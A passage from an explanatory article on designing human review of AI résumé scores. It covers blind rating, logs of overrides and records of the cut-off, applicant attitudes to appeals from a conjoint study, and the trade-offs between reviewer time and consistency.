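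Having the reviewer rate each application before seeing its score adds little time per application, but the reviewer can no longer skip the ones with low scores. It also gives the employer ratings that the score hasn't influenced, which the employer needs to work out how much weight to give the reviewer and the score.

Hiring research gives only indirect support for delaying a recommendation. The experiments compared recruiters who saw a recommendation with recruiters who didn't, so they show that advice changes choices but not that delaying it helps. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran a direct test in another field, asking people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice, including one in which they had to decide first, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Participants liked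 those designs less, so employers can expect some resistance.

### Written reasons and a record of the cut-off

A log of overrides records who departed from the score, in which direction and why. It should cover high scorers whom a reviewer rejects as well as low scorers whom she advances. Otherwise, the employer might notice a generous reviewer but overlook one who turns away qualified people. The employer could also use later performance data to check whether overrides improved hiring, since at some firms they made it worse.

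A useful reason refers to something another person can check, such as "the software missed eight years of payroll work at a previous employer". "Not a good fit" is less useful because it could apply to any rejected applicant. If reviewers must log a reason only when they disagree with the score, they can finish fastest by agreeing. An employer can reduce this temptation by also asking for reasons for a random sample of cases where the reviewer followed the score.

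A record of the cut-off can be shorter. The recruitment manager might write that she chose 75 on 3 March because the team could read about 160 applications, that nobody had compared scores with job performance, and that she will check the cut-off again after 500 applications or when the vendor changes its model. Recording the actual reason would help prevent anyone from later describing 75 as a standard of competence.

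For now, the recommendation to keep both records is based on what an employer may have to prove in law and on how easily cut-offs drift. Laboratory research gives some support for the idea that accountability makes people more careful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students on a simulated flight task made fewer errors from following automation when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A reviewer who types the same three words into a box 200 times may not feel accountable in that way.

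### What applicants think of appeals

An appeal gives a rejected applicant a fresh review by a person, but most applicants won't ask for one. At a correlation of 0.3, if one in twenty of the 841 applicants below 75 appeals and those 42 people are typical of that group, about seven of them will be suitable. The other 138 suitable applicants will stay rejected, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

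Appeals may still matter to applicants for other reasons. In 2026, Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and what protections they offered. Researchers use this design, called a conjoint experiment, to measure how much each feature contributes to people's choices.

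| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
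| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

People valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%. If they valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues think that people may value the respect an appeal shows them, but they can't rule out other explanations. For example, applicants might doubt that an appeal to an error-prone employer would work.

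The first two rows suggest that applicants' feelings about a system are a poor way to judge it. A human can see the people the AI would reject only when the AI just makes suggestions, yet applicants preferred that system by only three percentage points over one in which a human sees only those who pass. Many seem to be reassured by having a human anywhere in the process. An employer could therefore gain most of the goodwill without reviewing any low-scoring applicants.

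Participants in the experiment came from the research website Prolific and made hypothetical choices. Appealing also took them no effort, whereas a real appeal takes effort and may come too late. An appeal should go to someone who hasn't already rejected the applicant and who reads the application before seeing the score.

### Time and consistency

Employers may object that human review uses up the time the software saved and brings back the inconsistency it removed. Reading everything carefully would use up that time, but the designs above require much less reading.

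| What people read, at five minutes per application | Applications | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only those scoring 75 or more | 159 | 13 |
| Everyone in or above the review band, and a tenth of those below it | 361 | 30 |
| Every application | 1,000 | 83 |

The middle option takes 17 more hours than a plain cut-off and 53 fewer than reading everything. However, recruiters working without software may take less than 83 hours to read everything. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. At that speed, one person could read 1,000 in under nine hours, so a promise that a human has seen every application may not guarantee much scrutiny.

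The objection about inconsistency is stronger, because reviewers do weigh the same facts differently from one applicant to the next. But it matters much less inside a review band, where the scores are so similar that they are little help in predicting who will perform better. In the earlier example of a reviewer who disagrees with a score, the score correlates with performance at 0.5 in the full pool and the reviewer's judgement at 0.3. Among the 216 people in the band, both correlations fall to about 0.14 if all three measures follow bell curves. If the score correlates with performance at only 0.3 in the full pool, its correlation in the band is 0.08 and the reviewer's is 0.21.

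Reviewers can therefore decide cases within the band with little loss of accuracy, even when the score is much more accurate than they are overall. Accuracy could fall a lot if they overruled scores of 40 or 95 on instinct. Outside the band, they can still correct factual errors and have the software recalculate the score. Inside it, rating each applicant on the same criteria makes their decisions more consistent. The employer can measure this consistency by giving two reviewers the same 30 applications. If the two often disagree, it should clarify the criteria before relying on either reviewer.
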